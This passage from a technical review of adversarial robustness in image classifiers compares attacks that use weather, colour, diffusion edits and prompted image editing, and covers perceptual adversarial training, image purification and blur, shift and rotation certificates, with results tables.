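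| Model | Clean | PGD at 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% | 30.2% |
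| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% |

As in the early version, adversarial training helped ResNet-50, and L2 training helped more than L∞ training. But ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network with no adversarial training, came within about three points of the robust ConvNeXt-base, even though it had no resistance to small pixel changes.

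The averages don't show that the robust ConvNeXt did far better than ConvNeXt-V2-large against Snow and JPEG but much worse against Kaleidoscope. An attacker who can choose among the eight attacks would use whichever works best on each image, so a model's accuracy against that attacker is no higher than its lowest score. That accuracy is 0% for ConvNeXt-V2-large and at most 2.5% for the robust ConvNeXt.

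DINOv2 ranked first, but its UA2 score may be too high. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which suggests a weak attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 0.0% at all three budgets. The eight benchmark attacks also rely on PGD, so optimizing them better might lower DINOv2's UA2 too.

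Attacks like these need gradients. In one comparison, UA2 was 74.1% when the attacker tried 1,000 random settings per image and 7.2% when the attacker followed gradients. Random search beats gradient search on rotations and shifts because they have only three parameters, far fewer than these attacks have.

The same networks also rank differently on random and optimised changes. L2 training lowered a ResNet-50's average accuracy under the eight attacks from 55.2% to 43.2% when the attack settings were random, but raised it from 1.6% to 13.9% when they were optimised. It also increased the network's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 89.0%. Developers worried about bad weather could therefore reasonably choose a different model from those worried about attackers.

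In this version's labelling study, four people labelled each image from a list of classes or marked it as too corrupted, and Kaufmann and colleagues took the majority answer. That answer was correct for 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the attacked ones. Accuracy was lower for Glitch, at 80.2%, and another 16% of its images were marked as corrupted or ambiguous. The attacks therefore mostly preserve the labels, but a tester should lower the Glitch budget or leave out the images people can't name. Kaufmann and colleagues don't say which network the attacks targeted, which matters because attacks on robust networks are more likely to change what people see.

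### Weather, colour and generated edits

Researchers have kept developing the weather attacks. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, describe FogFool, which adds fog to satellite images. It starts with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern common in computer graphics, and adds six layers of it, each half as strong as the last and with detail twice as fine. The program blends the resulting mask C with white and then with the image x:

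F = (1 − w) · C + w

x′ = b · F + (1 − b) · x

Here w sets how white the fog is, and b sets how thick it is. The attack keeps both fixed and uses gradients to reshape C. It made classifiers give a chosen wrong answer on 97.67% of images in one dataset and 99.93% in another. Up to 83.74% of the images also fooled a network that the attack had not targeted.

By varying C from 0 to 1, an attacker can change a pixel value by up to b · (1 − w). If b is 0.3 and w is 0.6, that is 0.12, or about 31/255, on top of the even haze. Smoothing the mask keeps it from turning into pixel noise, so a tester has to report the amount of smoothing along with b and w. Nobody can shape real fog this precisely, so the realistic attacker is someone who edits the image file.

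Colour attacks change large areas smoothly. *Big but Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs from a few colour hints at particular places. Its attack, cAdv, removes a photograph's colour and searches for hints that make the recoloured version fool a classifier. To avoid unnatural colours, such as purple roads, it supplies the true colours wherever the network is confident about them.

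Changing the colouring network itself produced unnatural-looking images, but the new colours were often typical of the wrong class. For example, a classifier labelled a picture of a car as a tench, a kind of fish, after the road had turned blue. A second attack, tAdv, copies texture from an image that belongs to the target class and resembles the original image.

Whether people notice these changes seems to depend on the study. Bhattad and colleagues reported user scores of 43–48% for their attacks, where 50% would mean that people could not tell the altered images from real ones. But viewers in Fazlija and colleagues' later study rated cAdv images as clearly modified on average.

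The next step was to let an image generator make the change. Most such attacks use a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Convert the photograph into a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that the diffusion model works with.
2. Add noise to the latent, usually for only about a tenth of the model's full number of steps.
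3. Add a change δ to the noisy latent.
4. Have the diffusion model remove the noise, and convert the result back into an image.
5. Use the classifier's gradient to improve δ, and repeat.

Using more noise steps generally makes the attack stronger, but calculating the gradient normally requires storing every step. Pan and colleagues avoid this storage by using exactly reversible steps. They also restrict δ to coarse features, such as overall shape and layout, because changes to fine detail are less likely to fool other networks.

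The generator fills in plausible detail around whatever the attack changed, so the image can look realistic even when the object has become something else.

### Adversarial Scenario Attack

These attacks need gradients from the target model or a similar one. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) replaces gradients with written instructions. Its Adversarial Scenario Attack needs only the classifier's scores and submits at most 100 images to the classifier for each photograph.

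The attack uses two ready-made models. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google that can interpret images, writes the instructions, and the image editor FLUX.2 carries them out. The instructions may change the background, the weather and atmosphere, or the object's material and colour. They may not replace the object or ask for another class by name. The search works as follows:

1. Gemma looks at the photograph, its label and the results so far, and writes one instruction of each type.
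2. FLUX.2 makes the three edited images, and the attacker submits them to the classifier.
3. Each instruction p gets the score J(p), which is the classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the true class. A positive J means that the classifier made an error.
4. If there is an error, Gemma compares the edited image with the original. If it accepts the edit, the attack ends. If not, its objection goes into the record for the next round.
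5. Otherwise, the attack takes the best instruction and joins the others to it one at a time. It keeps each addition only if J rises.
6. In the next round, Gemma writes more specific versions of the best instruction and avoids whatever the losing ones had in common.

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a dog a score of 0.45 for "dog" and 0.35 for "wolf" after the instruction "thick fog at dusk", so J is −0.10. If adding "on wet cobblestones" changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.38, J rises to −0.02 and the addition stays. If adding a silvery coat then raises J to 0.04, the classifier has made an error and Gemma checks the picture.

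Song and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-like images. The table compares it with MCGAttack, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison on most of these classifiers:

| Classifier | Scenario attack | Average queries when successful | MCGAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.8% |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
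| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

Most successful attacks needed far fewer than the 100 queries allowed. An upload filter that blocks an account after its first rejected picture would still stop many of them. The whole process took about 26 seconds per image on one Nvidia B200 chip, so a tester could cover 1,000 images in just over seven hours.

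The comparison with MCGAttack mainly shows how much freedom the new attack has. MCGAttack makes limited pixel changes, while an instruction can replace everything around the object. The query limit and the three types of edit don't restrict how far the image may change, so the results have no ε. To make such a test repeatable, the tester has to record the editor, the model that writes the instructions, its prompts and the query limit.

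The two adversarially trained networks did worse than any of the ordinary ones, but this is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Both are old designs trained against one-step attacks, and Song and colleagues did not test any of the leading RobustBench models.

Images edited to fool Swin, ConvNeXt or Vision Mamba also fooled the other ten networks, in 49–54% of attempts on average. ABBA's camera movements were much less effective on networks they were not designed for. DiffAttack did better than the scenario attack when it used ConvNeXt's gradients, averaging 76.3% compared with 56.9%, with ConvNeXt itself included.

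Song and colleagues then reused successful instructions on 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 47–50% of the edited images. But this count includes every error after the edit, and an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of unedited ImageNet photographs, so perhaps half of the errors would have happened anyway. Running the same photographs through the editor with a harmless instruction would show how many errors the specific wording adds.

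### Who checks the edited labels

The success rates depend on Gemma's judgement that the changed image still shows the same object, and Song and colleagues report no human check of those judgements. Gemma also writes the instruction for each change. If it can't tell two species of bird apart, it may write an instruction that turns one into the other by changing the plumage, and then approve the result.

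Edits to colour and material are especially risky because some ImageNet classes depend on them. A green sports car is still a sports car, but an indigo bunting with red feathers is no longer recognisable as one. Backgrounds can also cause problems because ImageNet has a class for lakesides, so a classifier that answers "lakeside" for a dog beside a lake has named something in the picture. Song and colleagues partly addressed this by not counting an answer as an error if the instruction had mentioned that class, which affected 0.9–6.5% of instructions.

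The edits would still succeed often even if a fair number of the labels were wrong. If people rejected a fifth of the successful edits for ResNet-50, the success rate would fall from 94.1% to about 75%. It would fall below 50% only if they rejected nearly half. People who have not seen the originals could label a random sample of 300 successful edits to estimate the actual rejection rate.

### Images with no original

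Reznik and colleagues generated images from scratch instead of altering a photograph. They wanted to know whether robust classifiers divide images into classes as people do. They took four networks trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and used BigGAN, an image generator, to produce pictures on which two of the networks disagreed.

For each picture, they assigned one class to each network, such as "lion" to the first and "race car" to the second. They then searched for generator settings that minimised

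−log f₁(lion | x) − log f₂(race car | x)

This sum is close to zero only if each network is nearly certain of its own class. The search adjusted 130 numbers: 128 controlled the picture's general appearance and two controlled the mixture of the classes. In each round it tried 22 candidates and moved towards the better ones, without needing gradients. Three pictures for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs gave 1,008 images.

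Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. The table shows how often each network agreed with an individual person's choice on the pictures designed around that network:

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other people | 85.0–86.8% |

Agreement between the networks and people stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people agreed. When people said they were certain, the networks matched their answers 48.0–52.6% of the time, while the majority of other viewers matched them about 93% of the time.

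The design explains part of this result. When two networks disagree and a person has to choose one of their two answers, exactly one network is counted as right, so the average over the four networks has to be 50%. Individual networks can still score far from 50%. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a network that shared people's class boundaries scored 85.5–87.9%, which would have left the other three with an average of about 38%. The finding is that none of the four tested networks came close to such a high score.

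Testing networks that were not used to make the pictures avoids this problem. Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is smaller than the first comparison suggests, but it better estimates how far robust models in general differ from people on these pictures.

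These pictures have no original, so there is no perturbation to measure, and their only true label is the one people give. They are therefore not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and the results don't contradict the networks' robust accuracy at 4/255. That figure measures accuracy within small neighbourhoods around real photographs, and adversarial training doesn't directly teach a network where the boundaries between classes should be outside them.

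Among the 17 models, neither robust accuracy nor clean accuracy was significantly related to agreement with people, although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A tester therefore can't use high robust accuracy as evidence that a model will agree with people about heavily edited or generated images.

The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training makes this agreement worse. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people usually agreed with the robust network when a robust and an ordinary one disagreed. Viewers in the study also had to choose between two classes, even when a picture looked like neither.

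### Rain, relighting and vision-language models

Most of the models discussed so far choose one answer from a fixed list. Vision-language models, which connect images with text and can often answer questions about images, now do much of this work, but still few tests search for the visible changes that harm their performance most.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, attacked four versions of CLIP with artificial rain. The first stage blends a fixed layer of rain into the photograph and adjusts only its strength. The second adjusts the drops' brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur, and adds patches of light whose position, size and brightness the attack can also change. It uses the same gradient-free search method as Reznik and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on 300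 photographs of everyday objects, along with three earlier attacks that alter only light and shadow:

| Attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural light | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadow | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Relighting (ITA) | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Rain and lighting | 35% | 42% | 58% | 54% |

The same pictures also misled models that write captions. InstructBLIP's score fell from 76.5% to 42.9%, with another language model judging the captions.

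Some of these images may be hard for people too. The first stage allows the rain layer to make up up to 70% of the image, which would cut the photograph's own contrast to 30% of its original level. The attack penalises large differences from the original, but it uses automatic measures that cannot show whether people still recognise the object. The comparison also does not include untuned rain of the same strength, so it does not show how much of the damage comes from the search.

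Researchers have mostly tested newer models with preset changes. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families with 133 versions of common edits and corruptions. They used two benchmarks, one of which was MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The changes were not tuned to the models, but the most damaging ones, enlarging and warping the images, still caused losses of up to 34 percentage points.

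How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much the models' performance dropped. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. A tester who sets budgets by appearance alone could therefore miss the most damaging changes.

A model can answer some of the questions without the images, so Saxena and colleagues also measured accuracy without them. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% with the images and 40.0% without them. Its worst loss of accuracy, 33.9 points, therefore removed 70% of what it gained from having the images.

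*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also covers segmentation, in which a model marks the outline of each object. It reports that adversarial training and removing some of a model's internal components can improve robustness, but often make the model worse in other ways.

When a model answers questions about pictures, it is harder to tell whether altering a picture has changed the right answer. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when turned upside down, but the answer to "What is at the top of the picture?" changes. Inverting the colours, which lowered the models' scores on MMBench by 10.1 points, changes the answers to questions about colour. Some of the answers marked wrong after flips and colour changes may therefore be correct for the altered picture. A tester has to check each question against its altered image and, where the answer has changed, correct the expected answer or drop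 the question.

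## Training and certifying models against visible changes

A developer who expects attackers to rotate or shift images can train the model on whichever of several random movements it handles worst, as Engstrom and colleagues did. Unforeseen changes are harder to prepare for. The developer can try to train for many kinds of change at once, clean each image before classifying it, or prove that a given range of changes is harmless.

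### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues took the first approach. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), is adversarial training with a limit on the LPIPS distance d instead of on pixel changes:

min over θ of Σ [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

PGD's projection step has no simple equivalent for a distance that a neural network computes, so the main attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), uses a penalty. It maximizes

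M(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where M is the highest score for any wrong class minus the score for the true class. The penalty is zero inside the budget. If ε is 0.5, λ is 10 and the image has reached a distance of 0.6, the penalty is 1, so going that far pays off only if it raises M by more than 1. In a test, LPA adjusts λ and finally pulls the image back inside the budget.

Training uses the usual adversarial training loop but replaces PGD with a faster version of LPA that skips the search for λ and the final correction. This faster attack sometimes exceeds the budget, which does little harm in training but would invalidate a test.

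PAT comes in two versions. PAT-AlexNet computes LPIPS with a separate, fixed network. PAT-self uses the classifier itself, so the distance measure changes during training.

The table shows accuracies for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. "All four" is the share of images that the model classified correctly under each of the four attacks listed before it.

| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | stAdv warp | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
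|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| stAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

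PAT-self took a quarter as long to train as a network trained on all four attacks, and did about as well against the four together. On ImageNet-100, it withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training.

Although PAT gave broader robustness, PAT-self scored 19 points lower than L∞ training under the L∞ attack, and PAT-AlexNet's clean accuracy was 23 points lower than with ordinary training. Against the stAdv attack, PAT-AlexNet outperformed even stAdv training on CIFAR-10, but both versions of PAT did much worse than stAdv training on ImageNet-100.

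The last column is the most worrying because LPA stays within an LPIPS budget, the kind of limit PAT trains for, yet it reduced the best PAT network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. So PAT makes a network more resistant to several weaker attacks, but not robust to LPIPS-bounded changes in general. The warp and recolouring scores may also be too high, because each comes from a single attack, while Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for the L∞ and L2 tests.

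Laidlaw and colleagues also designed PAT for a narrower range of changes than this report covers. They wanted to cover changes that people would not notice, and left out obvious ones such as stickers. PAT networks did better than other adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C's preset corruptions, but this does not show how they would handle fog or blur that an attacker had tuned.

Addepalli and colleagues found that ordinary LPIPS does not distinguish real changes of class from harmless changes. Raising the LPIPS budget to include clearly visible changes could therefore teach a network to ignore real changes of class.

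### Cleaning the image with NAPPure

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to undo the attack before classification. DiffPure, an earlier method of this kind, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's pixel noise. This is less suited to blur, since a blurred image can be free of noise.

NAPPure, by Nan and colleagues, looks for both the clean image x and the settings a of the change that produced the received image x′. For blur, a is the kernel, and for a warp it is the deformation field. NAPPure minimizes

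E‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(a) + λ₂ · ‖x′ − T(x, a)‖²

In the first term, the method adds random noise σn to the candidate image, and a diffusion model D removes it. The term is small if the result is close to x, as it tends to be for typical images. The second term penalizes strong changes. The third is small if applying the change T to the candidate reproduces the received image.

Suppose the received image contains the row 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255. This could be an unaltered soft edge, or a sharp edge (0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255) after a three-pixel average. Both explanations reproduce the row exactly, so the third term is zero either way. The second term is zero for "no blur" and about 0.67 · λ₁ for the average, so NAPPure returns the sharp edge only if that lowers the first term by more than this difference. Sharpening would be a mistake if the edge really was soft, and the row alone doesn't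 contain enough information to tell.

The search starts from the received image, with the settings at "no change". It then alternates gradient steps on the image and the settings, usually for 500 rounds.

Nan and colleagues tested this on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The warp could move pixels by up to 3 places before smoothing, and the patch was a 7 × 7 square in the centre of the image.

| Defence | Clean | Pixel noise, 8/255 | Blur | Warp | Patch |
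|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on the same change | 74–87% | 35.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 76.4% |
| DiffPure | 89.3% | 79.1% | 59.4% | 23.1% | 69.7% |
| NAPPure, told the type of change | 84–92% | 82.8% | 66.4% | 48.2% | 76.8% |
| NAPPure, not told the type | 87.3% | 76.6% | 60.5% | 25.4% | 76.4% |

NAPPure more than doubled DiffPure's accuracy on warped images, but only when Nan and colleagues told it that the images had been warped. The version that had to consider all four types of change was clearly better than DiffPure only on patches. Its other differences from DiffPure were 1–3 points, and each score has a standard error of about two points because the test used 512 images.

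The version that was not given the type of change did better on traffic signs. It beat DiffPure by about 15 points on both blur and warps. It scored 54.5% to DiffPure's 30.0% against an attack that combined all four changes at reduced strength. On ImageNet, even the version that was given the type scored about the same as DiffPure on blur, 21.5% to 20.8%.

All four types were on NAPPure's list, so these tests don't show how it handles fog, generated edits or other changes it has no formula for.

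### Whether the attack took the cleaning into account

These scores mean little unless the attacker tried to fool the purifier and the classifier together. For example, Xiao and colleagues defeated an averaging filter with their warp attack once they accounted for the filter.

Nan and colleagues call their attacks white-box and say they made them separately for each defence. But their attack formula maximizes the classifier's loss on the altered image without first passing the image through the purifier. They also do not explain how the attacks would compute gradients through 500 rounds of random noise and adjustments. It is therefore unclear whether they adapted the attacks to NAPPure.

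The pixel-noise results are another reason for doubt. NAPPure scores 82.8% at 8/255, nine points above the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, and DiffPure scores 79.1%, five points above it. A weak attack is a more likely explanation than two record-breaking defences. The tests used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The adversarially trained network in the comparison was also poor, scoring 35.4%, while the network Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 44.0% under the full AutoAttack.

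The blur and warp figures are best read as upper limits. A tester could lower them by running a grid of motion blurs, or a few hundred random warps, through the purifier and the classifier together, which doesn't require solving the gradient problem. The tester should also repeat each promising setting several times, because the purifier's random noise can change the classifier's output.

### What a blur certificate proves

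A certificate rules out every error within a stated set of changes, so its result doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. For visible changes, that set can be a range of settings, such as every Gaussian blur up to a certain strength.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapted randomized smoothing to such changes. Its blur defence takes its vote over randomly blurred copies of the image instead of noisy ones. The proof works because the variances of successive Gaussian blurs add up. If an attacker blurs an image with a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the defender then blurs it with a standard deviation of 4, the result is the same as a single blur with a standard deviation of 5, because the variances, 9 and 16, add up to 25.

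Suppose the defender draws each blur's variance from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The share of draws above any value α is then e^(−α/10), and those draws have the same distribution as all the draws with α added to each. So if an attacker has already added a blur of variance α, the network receives images whose total blur has the same distribution as the defender's blurs above α on the clean image.

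Now suppose that the network is wrong on at most 1% of the random blurs of the clean image. In the worst case, all of those errors lie above α, and the error rate on the attacked image is

0.01 / e^(−α/10)

The vote stays correct as long as this is below one half, which means α < 10 · ln 50 ≈ 39. The certificate covers every Gaussian blur with a standard deviation up to about 6.2 pixels, including untested ones.

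| Errors on random blurs of the clean image | Largest certified variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.1 | 6.3 pixels |
| 10% | 16.1 | 4.0 pixels |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.5 pixels |

In practice, the defender has to estimate the error rate. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random blurs per image and a cautious estimate that leaves a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate.

The proof does not cover motion blur, a defocus disk or ABBA's uneven kernels, because their effects do not combine with Gaussian blur in the same way. Strictly, it also does not cover a Gaussian-blurred picture saved as an ordinary image file, because saving rounds each pixel value, a tiny extra change that the calculation leaves out.

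### Shifts, and why rotation is harder

Two whole-pixel shifts in a row also equal a single shift if mirrored pixels fill the edges. This fails with black edges, because content that leaves the frame is lost. But there are only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so a defender can test them all. About 31,400 shifts are within 100 pixels, and testing every one proves, without further mathematics, that a model is robust to them on a given image if it is right each time.

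Rotation involves interpolation, which breaks the addition rule. A row of five pixels shows the problem. Take the values 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 and move them half a pixel to the right, mixing neighbouring values equally:

- After one half-pixel shift: 0, 0, 50, 50, 0
- After two half-pixel shifts: 0, 0, 25, 50, 25
- After a single one-pixel shift: 0, 0, 0, 100, 0

Shifting an image by half a pixel twice blurs a bright spot that a single one-pixel shift would keep sharp. Likewise, rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a different picture from rotating it once by 30 degrees. A defender who adds a random rotation therefore cannot treat it and the attacker's rotation as one combined rotation.

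Li and colleagues went back to pixel noise for this case:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles within the range.
2. At each angle, classify many noisy copies. If the true class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the answer is safe for any further pixel change with an L2 size below R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.
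3. Calculate how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest tested one.
4. If that distance is smaller than the smallest R, the whole range is safe.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Images with strong contrast far from the centre change quickly as they turn, so they need more closely spaced angles. The method also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so the classifier can't use the corners.

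The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack, for 500 images from each dataset. "Smoothed" means the networks with Li and colleagues' defence.

| Dataset and range | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur up to 4 pixels | 63.6% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian blur up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| ImageNet, shifts up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
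| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet, resizing by up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the smoothed network's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For blur on ImageNet, the two are only one percentage point apart, so the robust accuracy is known to within a point.

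However, certification does not always make a network more robust. Against rotation attacks on ImageNet, the smoothed network did no better than the ordinary one despite its guarantee, and against resizing attacks it did 13 points worse.

The CIFAR-10 blur range is also very wide. A standard deviation of 4 pixels is an eighth of the image's width, and many objects would probably be unrecognisable at that strength. A certificate for a narrower range might cover more images and be more useful.

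Li and colleagues also certified some combinations of changes. With blur, shifts, brightness and contrast changes combined, 32.8% of ImageNet images passed for blurs of up to about 3.2 pixels, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. Separate certificates for blur and for shifts would not have covered an image that was both blurred and shifted.

Other methods analyse the network itself instead of taking a vote. As an image rotates, its pixel values follow curves, which *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses between bounds made of straight pieces. Splitting the range of angles into small steps also helps, but an image is certified only if every step passes. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction into 200 steps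 on MNIST. The verifier proved 82.1% of the steps safe, but only 15% of the images passed all 200.

Reporting the number of steps as the headline result would make the network look more than five times as robust as it is. Ranges can also be too narrow to matter. Another test in the same paper allowed rotations of only 2 degrees, while Engstrom and colleagues' attack used rotations of up to 30 degrees.

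### Proofs for particular blur kernels

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, certify networks against motion blur, uniform blur and sharpening without random votes. They mix the kernel that changes nothing, I, with a chosen kernel P:

K(z) = (1 − z) · I + z · P

The strength z ranges from 0 to a chosen limit. For a three-pixel motion blur, the weights along the line are z/3, 1 − 2z/3 and z/3. At z = 0.6 they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

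Every pixel value then changes linearly with z, so a simple extra layer in front of the network can produce all the blurred versions from z alone. A program called a verifier computes the lowest and highest value that each later signal in the network can take. If the true class still scores highest in the worst combination of these values, the image is certified. If not, the verifier splits the range of z, checks each part separately, and also searches for a blur that causes an error.

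The table shows how many of 50 CIFAR-10 images passed on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. The network classified all 50 correctly before blurring.

| Kernel size | Largest z | Uniform blur | Motion blur, 0° | Motion blur, 45° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 42 | 40 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 40 |

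The verifier found an actual error for every image that did not pass, so these counts are exact for the ranges tested.

The ranges don't fully match how blur varies in real photographs. At z = 0.2, a nine-pixel kernel produces a sharp image with a faint blurred copy on top, whereas a camera that moves less produces a shorter blur. The range from no blur to a nine-pixel motion blur therefore doesn't include a five-pixel one. A shorter blur can do more damage than a longer one, as it did with the stripes, so a defender needs a separate proof for each length.

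The same is true of direction, since proofs for 0 and 45 degrees do not cover 30 degrees. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues let each kernel weight vary separately, which covers the angles in between, and added pixel noise of up to 0.04, or about 10/255. Pixel noise alone caused errors in 0–20% of their test cases, depending on the network, and mixtures of fixed kernels caused errors in up to 53%. Varying the weights separately and adding noise caused errors in 65–99%, even though the comparison counted only images within an LPIPS distance of 0.4 of the original.

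Some of that increase may come from changes in brightness rather than blur. In the example for angles from 0 to 45 degrees, eleven weights can each take any value from 0 to 1/5 and need not add up to 1. The image can therefore range from black, when all the weights are zero, to more than twice its original brightness, when all are 1/5. The LPIPS limit excludes the most extreme cases, but a fairer test of camera shake would require the weights to add up to 1.

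Allowing every possible kernel makes proofs much harder. An older method lets each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels. When Brückner and Lomuscio tried this method on four sets of networks, it certified no images, even with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods.

That failure also matters for warps. If a warp moves each pixel by at most one place, interpolation gives a value between the lowest and highest in the 3 × 3 neighbourhood. A proof for all those values would cover every such warp, however irregular, but the requirement is far too strict for the network to meet. Testing closely spaced parameter values, as Li and colleagues did for rotation, is also impractical, because a free warp of a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 parameters. A defender can certify robustness to simple movements such as rotation, but for free warps the best available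 evidence is still that the model withstands a strong attack.

### A certified range taken from a real sensor

The certificates above use ranges that researchers chose for their experiments. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) takes its ranges from a product, an airborne infrared system that detects wildfires. A new fire is so far away that it covers less than a pixel, and the lens spreads the fire's light over a 5 × 5 patch of pixels. Manufacturing tolerances make this spread differ slightly between sensors.

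The proof has to show that the system still reports the fire for every combination of four numbers, which are the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the pixel, the width of the blur and the brightness. The manufacturer's blur formula was too complicated for the verifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and placed this in front of the detector. They then ran one test for each of 2,011 background images, with a limit of four hours:

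| Result | Images | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 548 | 27% | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Missed fire found | 212 | 11% | 44 seconds |
| No answer in time | 1,251 | 62% | – |

The detector has only about 92,000 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the ResNet-18 that Brückner and Lomuscio tested, yet every test on the ResNet-18 finished. The two studies used different verifiers, but the number of settings that can vary seems to matter more than the size of the network.

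The certified figure is 27%, counting tests that ran out of time as uncertified. Excluding those tests would raise it to 72%, but they may well include many of the difficult images. The proofs also apply to the imitation of the blur formula, not the formula itself. The imitation's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise in validation tests, but Refaeli and colleagues have not yet proved this for every setting.
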